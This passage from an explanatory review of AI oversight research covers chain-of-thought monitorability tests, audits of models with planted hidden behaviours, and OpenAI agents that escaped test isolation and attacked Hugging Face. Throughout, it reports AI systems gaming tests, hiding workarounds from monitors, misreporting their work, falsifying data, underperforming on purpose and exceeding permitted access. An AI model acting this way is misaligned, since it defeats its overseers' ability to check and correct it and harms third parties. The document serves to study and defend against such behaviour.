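Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires taking part in decisions, and that better tools for reviewing finished work are not enough. Several participants said Pista had drawn their attention to something they would have missed. But the experiment did not isolate the effect of earlier involvement, because people using Pista also saw formulas and reasons that the ordinary agent did not show. To test whether timing matters, researchers would have to give a comparison group the same step-by-step information after the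 agent had finished.

Involvement can also make people less careful. One participant trusted Pista more and so felt less need to check thoroughly. A user who has approved ten sensible steps may look less closely at the eleventh, much like the programmers who had just completed a correct task. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, people described approving an agent's commands without examining them. Sabouri and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which plausible but flawed plans easily misled users, so asking users to approve a plan at the start offers limited protection.

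Catching a misaligned agent this way would be harder than catching a wrong formula, because a user could approve each command that produced the lookup table without noticing how they fit together. The user would also have to be present while the agent worked, and eight of the twelve participants in the first Microsoft study wanted to leave it running while they did something else.

Another experiment compared ways of overseeing computer-use agents. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, the choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users were exposed to more than it affected their ability to correct them. A good strategy could therefore reduce harm by keeping the agent away from risky actions, even if users became no better at correcting them.

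## Tests of whether models' explanations are true

If an explanation leaves out what drove a model's behaviour, even a careful reader cannot detect a wrong goal from it. Researchers can measure such omissions without human readers. They change something, such as a line in a question, and check whether the model's explanation of its answer mentions the change. For an agent, they can compare its final report with the log of its actions.

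### The hint test

The best-known measurement has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask the question again with a clue that points to another option, such as a remark that an expert favours C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. Check whether the chain of thought in those cases mentions the clue.

If the model switches to C and gives a chemical argument for it without mentioning the expert, the argument may be plausible, but it leaves out the remark that changed the answer. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose chain of thought mentions the clue.

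*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes two early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that chains of thought can be systematically unfaithful. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that when models used hints, the rate at which they mentioned them was often below 20%.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports a much higher figure for open-weight models, which anyone can download. These models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. The figures come from a generous method, counting keywords. A model that wrote "I should ignore the expert's remark" and then chose the expert's option would presumably count as having acknowledged the hint. The figures therefore don't show how much models have improved since 2025, but they do suggest that someone who reads only the answers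 will usually see no sign of the hint. The newest commercial models are also harder for outsiders to test, because many developers show them only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit a hint that the full text mentioned.

Some of the most capable models still give misleading explanations of their answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "Patient Opinion", a set of health questions in which an added clue shifted Astra's answers. Astra's chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for the new answer. Its final answers cited the clue more often than those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the final answer was sometimes more useful than the reasoning for detecting the clue's influence.

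Another test measures whether a model's answer depends on its written steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. Some models trained specifically to reason depended on their steps much more. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of short texts and solving school maths problems, which a strong model may be able to do without writing out its reasoning. The result shows that a chain of thought can be largely optional on easy tasks, but not that the text is false. An unnecessary step can still be true, and removing it may change nothing because another sentence repeats it.

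### How monitorability differs from faithfulness

A chain of thought can be monitorable without being entirely faithful. Suppose the coding agent had written, "The tests cover only these programs, so I'll store their outputs", but left out that it had first failed to repair its real compiler. A monitor could still catch the cheating from this incomplete account. A chain of thought can also be faithful but not monitorable, for example if it gives a complete account in private shorthand that the monitor can't read.

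*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures monitorability by examining the text of a model's reasoning. A language model grades the text for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models scored highly. But an explanation can be legible and appear complete without being true, as a textbook account of a compiler would be if the program were actually a lookup table. Emmons and colleagues say that their method measures monitorability by default and cannot replace tests on models that are trying to evade monitoring.

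In 2025, Guan and colleagues took a more direct approach with a set of tests that several developers now use. One model performs a task. A second model, the monitor, then answers a question about what the first one did, and the researchers know the right answer.

| Type of test | What the monitor must work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a change to the input influenced the answer | A hint added to a question |
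| Process | Which steps the model took | The theorems it used to solve a maths problem |
| Outcome property | Whether the behaviour has a known property | Whether code games its scoring |

The hint test thus becomes one part of a wider measurement. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the formula for the score, which researchers call g-mean²:

g-mean² = H × (1 − F),

where H is the monitor's detection rate and F its false alarm rate. A monitor that catches 80% of the bad cases and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25.

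The score does not depend on how common bad behaviour is, so it makes models easier to compare but is a poor guide to a supervisor's workload. If one action in 1,000 were bad, the monitor that scores 0.72 would raise about 125 false alarms for each bad action it caught.

Intervention tests also have to allow for chance, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers collected 30 answers to each question with the intervention and 30 without it. They used separate answers to choose the questions on which the intervention mattered and to score the monitor. Using the same answers for both would have favoured questions on which chance had exaggerated the effect.

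Even when a clue works, the model would sometimes have found the right answer without it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that takes this into account:

score = min(P(flag | clue present, answer right) / R, 1),

where R is the smallest share of right answers that must be due to the clue. In an invented case, a model answers 30% of questions correctly without the clue and 90% with it. At least 60 of every 90 right answers are then due to the clue, so R is two-thirds. A monitor that attributes half of the right answers to the clue scores 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75. But a monitor that attributes all of them to the clue gets the full score of 1, because this formula does not penalise false alarms as g-mean² does.

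### The decrease in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran Guan and colleagues' tests and some of its own on both models, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and varying what the monitor could see.

| What the monitor saw of the model's work | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
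| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decrease in the first row came from shorter chains of thought, some nearly empty, which left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared long chains of thought of the same length, the gap largely closed in three test environments but remained in two others, including the health questions with the patient's opinion.

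In one environment, the models worked on coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. Sol described its workaround fairly openly as bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code modularisation. OpenAI says Astra's wording isn't necessarily deliberate concealment. It still makes the workaround harder for the monitor to detect, because the description looks much like one of legitimate work.

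The higher scores for actions were partly real. On the health questions, for example, Astra's answers more often showed that it had used the clue. Other gains came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. A record of actions also does not always show why a model did something. If an agent does badly on a safety test, its actions may look the same whether it lacked the ability or failed on purpose.

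In a simulation based on 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misaligned behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI regards this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, but the monitor may also have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour because Astra is less monitorable. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since serious flags covered behaviour such as deleting data without approval, which a monitor can detect from the model's actions.

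OpenAI also measured how well the models could control their own reasoning. It gave them instructions such as writing the chain of thought only in lowercase letters. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. The more easily a model can control how it writes its reasoning, the less a reader can assume that the reasoning is unguarded, although following a harmless style instruction is not itself deception.

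Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI does not yet know why. The company is fairly confident that the training put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. Developers hide the reasoning from automated graders as one way to preserve its value, but this was apparently not enough to prevent the change.

Other 2026 models show no comparable drop. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares Google's Gemma with a version that generates text by diffusion. The diffusion version wrote shorter chains of thought but was about as monitorable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes its model as matching GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size, on process tasks and one intervention test. Each comparison covers only two models, so these results don't show whether monitorability is falling across the industry.

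### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Chains of thought may be more useful for detecting misalignment than the low faithfulness rates in early hint tests suggest. A model can use the clue "an expert favours C" without writing any reasoning. If using the clue took a long calculation, the model would probably have to write some of it down. Korbak and colleagues gave the technical basis for this argument, which is that the text serves as the model's working memory on hard tasks. An incomplete chain of thought could then still contain the evidence a monitor needs. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argued for this view in a 2025 post by Von Arx, Deng and colleagues, *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*, which *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites.

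Several results fit the argument. Models didn't need most of their written steps on sentiment and school maths tasks, where writing should be optional if the argument is right. In Guan and colleagues' tests, monitors generally did better when the models wrote longer chains of thought. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to, but the company's findings suggest that this risk may be largely limited to tasks that don't require written reasoning.

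The chain of thought can also clarify what a model's actions leave ambiguous. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, and OpenAI published the institute's main findings. Astra often asked the user for permission to act, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Judging by its actions alone, Astra might have mistaken these messages for the user's permission, but in some cases its chain of thought showed that it had recognised them as automated.

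The argument is weaker when the harmful part of a task is easy, so it applies less to simple shortcuts than to elaborate plans. An agent may have to write a great deal to build a C compiler, but very little to decide to store the expected answers instead.

Models can also do a growing range of tasks without written reasoning. When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning in text, the model could still complete many more tasks than its predecessors. The AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of task it can complete this way, measured by the time a person would need, may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI does not plan to offer this setting to customers, but the ability makes written reasoning less necessary. If the trend continues, evidence from today's models will be less useful for judging how well monitors can supervise later ones.

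### What agents' reports leave out

An agent's closing report is another explanation that researchers can check, because the software around the agent independently records every action. In the 5,851 coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, a typical session had 59 actions and its report contained four claims. The reports mentioned only about one action in eleven, but this is not a sign of dishonesty, because a report that short has to leave most actions out.

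To test whether a reader can tell what happened from an agent's report, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave another model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken, such as reading files or running commands. Its lists scored 0.20 on average, where 1 means a perfect match in the number of actions of each kind. Reports were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code than in other sessions, so an unusually incomplete report is a poor warning sign.

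Reports also tended to follow the plan when the agent had not. Agents dropped an average of 27.7% of the steps they had planned. To see which record a report resembled more, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turned the plan P, the log L and the report R into sequences of action types and calculated

repair = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|.

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, and |R| is the number of steps in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports all three steps. All three reported steps match the plan but only two match the log, so the repair score is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

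The median score across all sessions was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). A reviewer who compared the report with the plan would find that they agreed, and would be most likely to be misled when the agent had done something else. The measure uses only six broad types of action, and it does not show that a report is wrong about the result or that the agent intended to mislead.

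The rate of false claims in the reports is unknown. A language model judged 35.3% of claims to be unsupported by the log, but this measurement failed a check against human judgment. In a sample of 99 claims, the model found support for 66, while a person reading the same logs found support for 36. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the rate. Individual cases are still informative. For example, one report stated that all tests had passed, although the log showed searches through the test files but no test run.

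A model's report can also contradict its actions. Cartagena and Teixeira pushed six models to misuse tools that gave access to sensitive data. Even when the instructions stressed safety, they recorded 219 cases in which the final text refused the request although the model had already tried to carry out the forbidden action. A refusal in the text is therefore poor evidence that the model didn't attempt the action. Because they set out to provoke misconduct, their results don't show how common such cases are in ordinary use.

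### Finding the choices a user should know about

A complete report would be as long as the log, so a good one has to pick out the choices that matter to the user. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a separate model, acting as a monitor, could find such choices. In one test, they used 50 real coding sessions in which the user had objected to something the agent did, and cut each record off just before the objection. They mixed these with 50 sessions that contained nothing the user needed to hear about. The monitors saw either the raw record or a version that grouped related requests, actions and results.

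| Monitor | Record | Important choices caught | False alarms | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Raw | 90% | 88% | 0.11 |
| | Grouped | 94% | 84% | 0.15 |
| Kimi K3 | Raw | 50% | 40% | 0.30 |
| | Grouped | 58% | 30% | 0.41 |
| GLM-5.3 | Raw | 46% | 36% | 0.29 |
| | Grouped | 54% | 16% | 0.45 |

The last column shows g-mean², calculated from the published rates. Luna had the highest detection rate, but it flagged nearly everything. The other two monitors did only slightly better than chance with the raw record. Grouping the evidence helped all three, mostly by reducing false alarms, although 50 cases of each kind are too few to measure modest differences precisely.

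In another test, Sun and colleagues changed programs so that they contradicted their documentation but still passed their existing tests. With grouped evidence, GLM-5.3 recognised 76% of the programs with such changes and raised false alarms on 12% of the others. The monitors probably did better than in the real sessions because the documentation stated what each program should do, whereas in the sessions they had to infer what the user would mind.

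Sun and colleagues also ran Codex on five research tasks adapted from documented problems. In one, the agent reported that a new configuration had raised a classifier's accuracy by 3.33 percentage points. It did not mention that some of the extra training examples were altered copies of the data used to measure accuracy, which can inflate the result. When Sun and colleagues made the agent review its evidence before reporting, it found the overlap and rejected the configuration. They ran each task only once under each condition and chose tasks where something was known to go wrong, so the study does not show how often agents leave out such facts.

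Another option is to write the explanation from the log instead of asking the agent for its own account. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the user's request into requirements. It marks a requirement as met only if it can cite evidence from the log, and it notes where the agent acted as if a requirement were met without such evidence. Both people and language models judged its explanations more faithful to the log than those from a model that was simply asked to explain the log.

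This method should expose a claim that tests passed when nobody had run them. It would work less well for the lookup table, because the log would correctly show that the visible tests passed. An explanation can match the log completely and still not reveal that the agent met the stated requirement in a way the user would reject.

### Asking a model to admit its faults

Developers can also train a model to report its own faults after it has answered. OpenAI has worked on this since December 2025 and calls the reports confessions. It now lists confessions and activation monitoring as possible ways to make up for less informative chains of thought. However, its system card gives no rates of true or false confessions for Astra.

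Judging the method requires knowing both how often a model admits its faults and how often it reports faults in sound answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are faulty, and a model admits 90% of the faults but also reports a fault in 10% of the sound answers. It would make 45 true admissions and 95 false ones, so a reviewer would have to check 140 answers to find 45 faults, which is still far less work than checking all 1,000.

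Tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, show that a model may not correct a false claim when asked about it. In a simulated research task, the model Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated false claims or withheld corrections. Seventeen runs are too few to estimate reliably how often it admits the falsification.

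Training a model to make honest admissions has the same weakness as training on any other measure. If the grader sees only that the lookup-table "compiler" passed its visible tests, it will reward the model for saying "I found no problems". Training a model to describe its own computation is harder still, because the trainer must know what the computation was to reward a true description. In experiments, researchers can avoid this problem by using an influence they introduced themselves, such as a hint or a planted fault.

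## Audits of models with planted faults

A researcher can plant a fault in a model, give the model to an investigator who doesn't know what the fault is, repeat the audit with different tools, and count how often each tool leads to the right answer. Unlike the people who guessed an agent's goal in Ms. Pacman, the investigator has no list of options to choose from.

Human teams played some of the earlier "auditing games". In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) summarise two of them. In one, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in its reward model. In the other, seeing only inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately performed below their ability. Such games are hard to repeat, because a team that knows the answer cannot search for it again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator,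 which can start afresh repeatedly.

### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 behaviours into copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular contexts. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. A third stores the expected answers to impossible programming problems and presents the result as a complete solution, much like the lookup-table "compiler".

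Each behaviour exists in four versions, making 56 models. Half learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations displaying it. Within each half, some models resist disclosing the behaviour more strongly than others, but few disclose it when asked.

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. It can chat with the audited model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. At the end it submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judges whether any of them is right. The investigator audits each model 16 times with each tool, so each tool's success rate comes from 896 runs.

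A run counts as a success even if nine of the ten guesses are wrong. Every model also has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark provides a detection rate but no false alarm rate. A developer who received ten guesses about an unfamiliar model would have to test each one, and all ten might be wrong.

### Tools that use outputs and tools that use activations

The investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat. The three most successful tools were all black-box tools that get the model to write something other than a normal reply.

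| Tool | What the model has to write | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | The continuation of a text that is not part of a conversation | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The rest of an answer whose opening words are already fixed | 51.6% |
| Ordinary chat | A reply | 35.5% |

For the first three rows, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and collected the results. When the investigator wrote its own prompts for the same three methods, it succeeded in only about 35% of runs, no more than with chat, so the methods were useful only with the helper.

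Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five white-box tools, including two kinds of steering:

- Sparse autoencoders list the features that are active in the model, each with a short description in words.
- Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- The logit lens translates activations from partway through the computation into the words the model is leaning towards at that point.
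- Steering changes the activations to push the model's answers in a chosen direction, either towards honesty or towards the kind of answer that prefilling produces.

On the easiest models to audit, which were trained on documents and resisted disclosure less, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on equally resistant models trained on conversations. On the more resistant models, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering helped most. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little on any group of models, and steering towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%.

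The success of black-box tools also depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. Text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because continuing a text resembles their training. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and resisted strongly, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of twelve did worse than chat. Nobody knows which of these groups a model with an accidental fault would resemble, so the overall averages are a poor predictor of success in a real audit.

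### The model that opposed AI regulation

One planted behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which the model expresses when it discusses specific legislation. An investigator who never raises the subject will not see it. The results below are for the easiest version of this model.

| What the investigator could use | Runs that found the behaviour (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 1 |
| Chat and sparse autoencoders | 8 |
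| Chat and activation oracles | 14 |
| Chat and prefilling with a helper | 15 |
| Chat and text completion with a helper | 15 |

The sparse autoencoder showed features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments, even though the prompts were general questions. The investigator then asked the model about various policies until its answers showed a bias against regulating AI in particular. Anyone could reproduce those answers without access to the activations. Redwood Research recommends using internal evidence this way, as a guide to finding behavioural evidence.

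This is a favourable case for white-box tools, but the black-box tools still did at least as well. Sheshadri and colleagues had also used this model as one of twelve for developing the tools, so the tools may work better on it than on an unfamiliar model.

No white-box tool helped the investigator detect the behaviour of the model that praises Anthropic's researchers. But when the model had to write users' messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

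### Evidence that did not lead to the right answer

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced informative output when tested separately but did not help the investigator find more behaviours. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

In two-thirds of runs, investigators who had text completion without a helper never used it. They succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that investigators reliably found using text completion with a helper. Spillner and colleagues found that people often leave explanations unused too.

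A tool could also distract investigators from a better approach. Petri, a program that tests models in simulated conversations, gave investigators summaries of 50 such conversations. Those who read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of their runs tested ideas from Petri. They were better at noticing that a model agreed with users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone). But they identified the model that withheld information to protect animals in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone. Similarly, steering towards honesty misled investigators by making models confess to misconduct they had not engaged in. Investigators pursued these false leads, much as participants in Masters and colleagues' experiment followed misleading route advice.

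Finally, investigators sometimes had relevant evidence but did not think of the right explanation. For the model that stores answers to programming problems, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats used in programming competitions. Investigators then asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for stored answers. In another case, summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, but investigators mistook this for flattery. The clinicians who saw a biased model highlight patients' bone density may have had a similar problem.

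These parallels do not show that people and AI investigators fail for the same reasons. For example, an AI investigator does not skip an explanation to finish work sooner, as a person might. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as investigators become more capable. For now, a tool's ability to produce relevant evidence is not enough to predict how many faults its users will find.

### Turning activations into readable text

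An investigator would have less to interpret if a tool described the activations in full sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models to do this together. One writes a description z of an activation h. The other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, producing R(z). Training reduces the average error,

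L = E‖h − R(z)‖².

They report the result as the share of variance explained,

1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. The score is 0 if the rebuilt activations are no closer than the average would be, and 1 if they are perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. A description has to carry information about the activation to score well, but nothing in the formula requires it to be true.

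Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits supposed errors in reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI investigator succeeded if it found the common cause of the model's many odd behaviours. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that investigators with the new tool and no access to the model's training data succeeded in 12 to 15% of audits. Without the tool, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the investigator got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found descriptions that linked this to known biases of reward models.

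This is a clear improvement, but at least 85% of the audits still failed. The tool did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that investigators found. It mainly helped them connect the behaviours to a common cause, whereas a sparse autoencoder showed features for individual behaviours but not the cause. Investigators who could search the documents from the first stage of the model's training did well without the new tool and gained nothing from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. The change is defensible because the old rule undervalued such evidence, but it makes comparisons with earlier audits less reliable.

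The descriptions often contain false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for general themes and for claims that recur at neighbouring points in the text. An investigator can check claims about the text by reading the text, but cannot check claims about what the model was computing that way.

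Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by rewarding true ones briefly at the end of training. Rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague. They also found that longer training could make the tool less useful for audits even while the rebuilt activations became more accurate. For example, the descriptions became worse at revealing what the model had recognised about the period of an old book. A description can score well on rebuilding by repeating the text the model has just read, but an auditor learns nothing new from this.

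At least some of the information comes from the activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied the method to twelve models that hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14 to 27% of the points examined. Models built on the same base model read the same text but had different secret words, so the tool could not have found the words by copying the text. However, a single hidden word is much simpler than a hidden goal.

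The same technique might help developers find out how further training has changed a model, a use that *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls promising.

### Training models to report what they have learned

Developers can also use planted behaviours to train a model to describe itself, because they know the correct answers. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that makes such models report what they have learned. They tested it on the *AuditBench* models, which were not used to train it.

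In Shenoy and colleagues' comparison, an investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with the add-on and 53% with the next-best tool. But Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58.0% for their own best tool, so the add-on's lead may be negligible. The add-on described the behaviour correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

Shenoy and colleagues also give a false alarm rate, which is rare in this research. They applied the add-on to two models that deliberately perform below their ability. It reported this behaviour in 33.0% of responses from those models and 15.8% of responses from models with other faults. The d′ is about 0.56, so a single report is weak evidence, although many reports from the same model would be stronger.

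The add-on's strengths differ from those of natural language autoencoders. With the add-on, a Llama version of the model that exploits reward-model errors revealed 16 of 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it. But its answers never stated that it was trying to score highly with reward models, so a developer could have corrected all 16 behaviours without removing their cause.

### From planted faults to natural ones

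The success rates in *AuditBench* do not directly show how well human auditors would do. A person might connect features about programming competitions with stored answers sooner than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, but could not read the results of 100 prompts as quickly. The main results also come from a single base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the tools may work differently on other models.

A more serious limit is that the faults are artificial. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a behaviour may be easier to find if it was trained in narrowly than if it emerged more gradually. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They planted harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models by several methods, and adjusted the training so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. How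 easily white-box tools revealed the quirk still varied greatly. It was often harder to find when the researchers had mixed it into the model's ordinary training instead of adding it afterwards, and usually harder still when the model had learned it from another model's answers.

Szablewski and colleagues conclude that their results cast "substantial doubt" on tests that use models with planted faults to measure how well interpretability works. Their models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones. If the pattern holds, white-box tools will probably find fewer natural faults than planted ones.

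Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short function that picks a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently caused the mistake.

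Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether white-box tools could help an AI investigator predict the effect of such changes. The investigator, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and judged whether a proposed change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. It did no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than with the conversation alone. The tools sometimes supplied useful information, but sometimes missed the cause or misled the investigator. Their output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder made the connection explicit in only 0.6% of the cases where the change did alter the behaviour.

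Karvonen and colleagues explain why the same tools do better on planted faults. Narrow training often leaves traces that have nothing to do with the current conversation, such as a secret word, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. A natural behaviour usually comes from something in the prompt, where it looks normal. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still expects oracles to be valuable for models that do much of their reasoning without writing it down, though it reports that clear limitations remain.

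Many of the natural behaviours were mistakes or oddities, so this experiment does not show that the tools would miss a natural hidden goal. The researchers also barred the investigator from changing the prompt and running the model again, which is the most direct method. Developers can often do this, but some questions have no such clean test, such as whether a model behaved well because it silently suspected that it was being tested. Developers already use activation tools to look for such suspicions, but they have no independent way to confirm the results.

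## Reports from deployed systems and the people who supervise them

Supervisors in real organisations, unlike investigators in an audit with planted faults, don't know whether there is anything to find. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills and had no permission to attack anyone outside it. OpenAI had recorded their chains of thought, but security alerts, rather than this reasoning, led it to the attack. The chains of thought later explained much of what the agents did.

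### How OpenAI found out

In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a program using one specified flaw. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. OpenAI's August technical report lists several occasions, before and after the attack of 11 to 13 July, when people saw part of what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
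| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still exchanging messages in June |
| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the crash of an internal service that agents had overloaded | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
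| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own investigation |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these earlier signs as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The responders found the message board on 27 June, but nobody stopped the test. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or understand its significance in early July. Detection therefore failed partly because information did not reach the people who could act on it.

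The company had focused its routine monitoring of chains of thought on internal coding agents, not on research runs like these, so the incident is poor evidence that a monitor reading the agents' reasoning would have missed the attack.

### What the reasoning revealed about motive

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They had about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

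The agents' motive was hard to infer from their actions alone. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove it had broken into the program. Within hours of setting up the board, agents worked out how to produce flags without breaking in. Yet hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face a few days later. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for answers in its datasets and may not have considered this cheating.

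The chains of thought suggest a different motive. Agents had concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Many had tasks that nobody could solve the right way, so they wanted to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. This motive would have been hard to infer from a log of the agents' actions, because it was based on a mistake.

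METR had a language model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
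| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 in solutions or earlier attempts. METR warns that these motives were often hard to tell apart. But OpenAI's own report, published the same day, says the agents were trying to find solutions online. Even unedited reasoning did not settle which motive the agents had. The motive affects what developers should do next, because hiding the solutions more carefully would not stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

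Both reports agree that impossible tasks played a large part, and the agents' behaviour supports this. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had not been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

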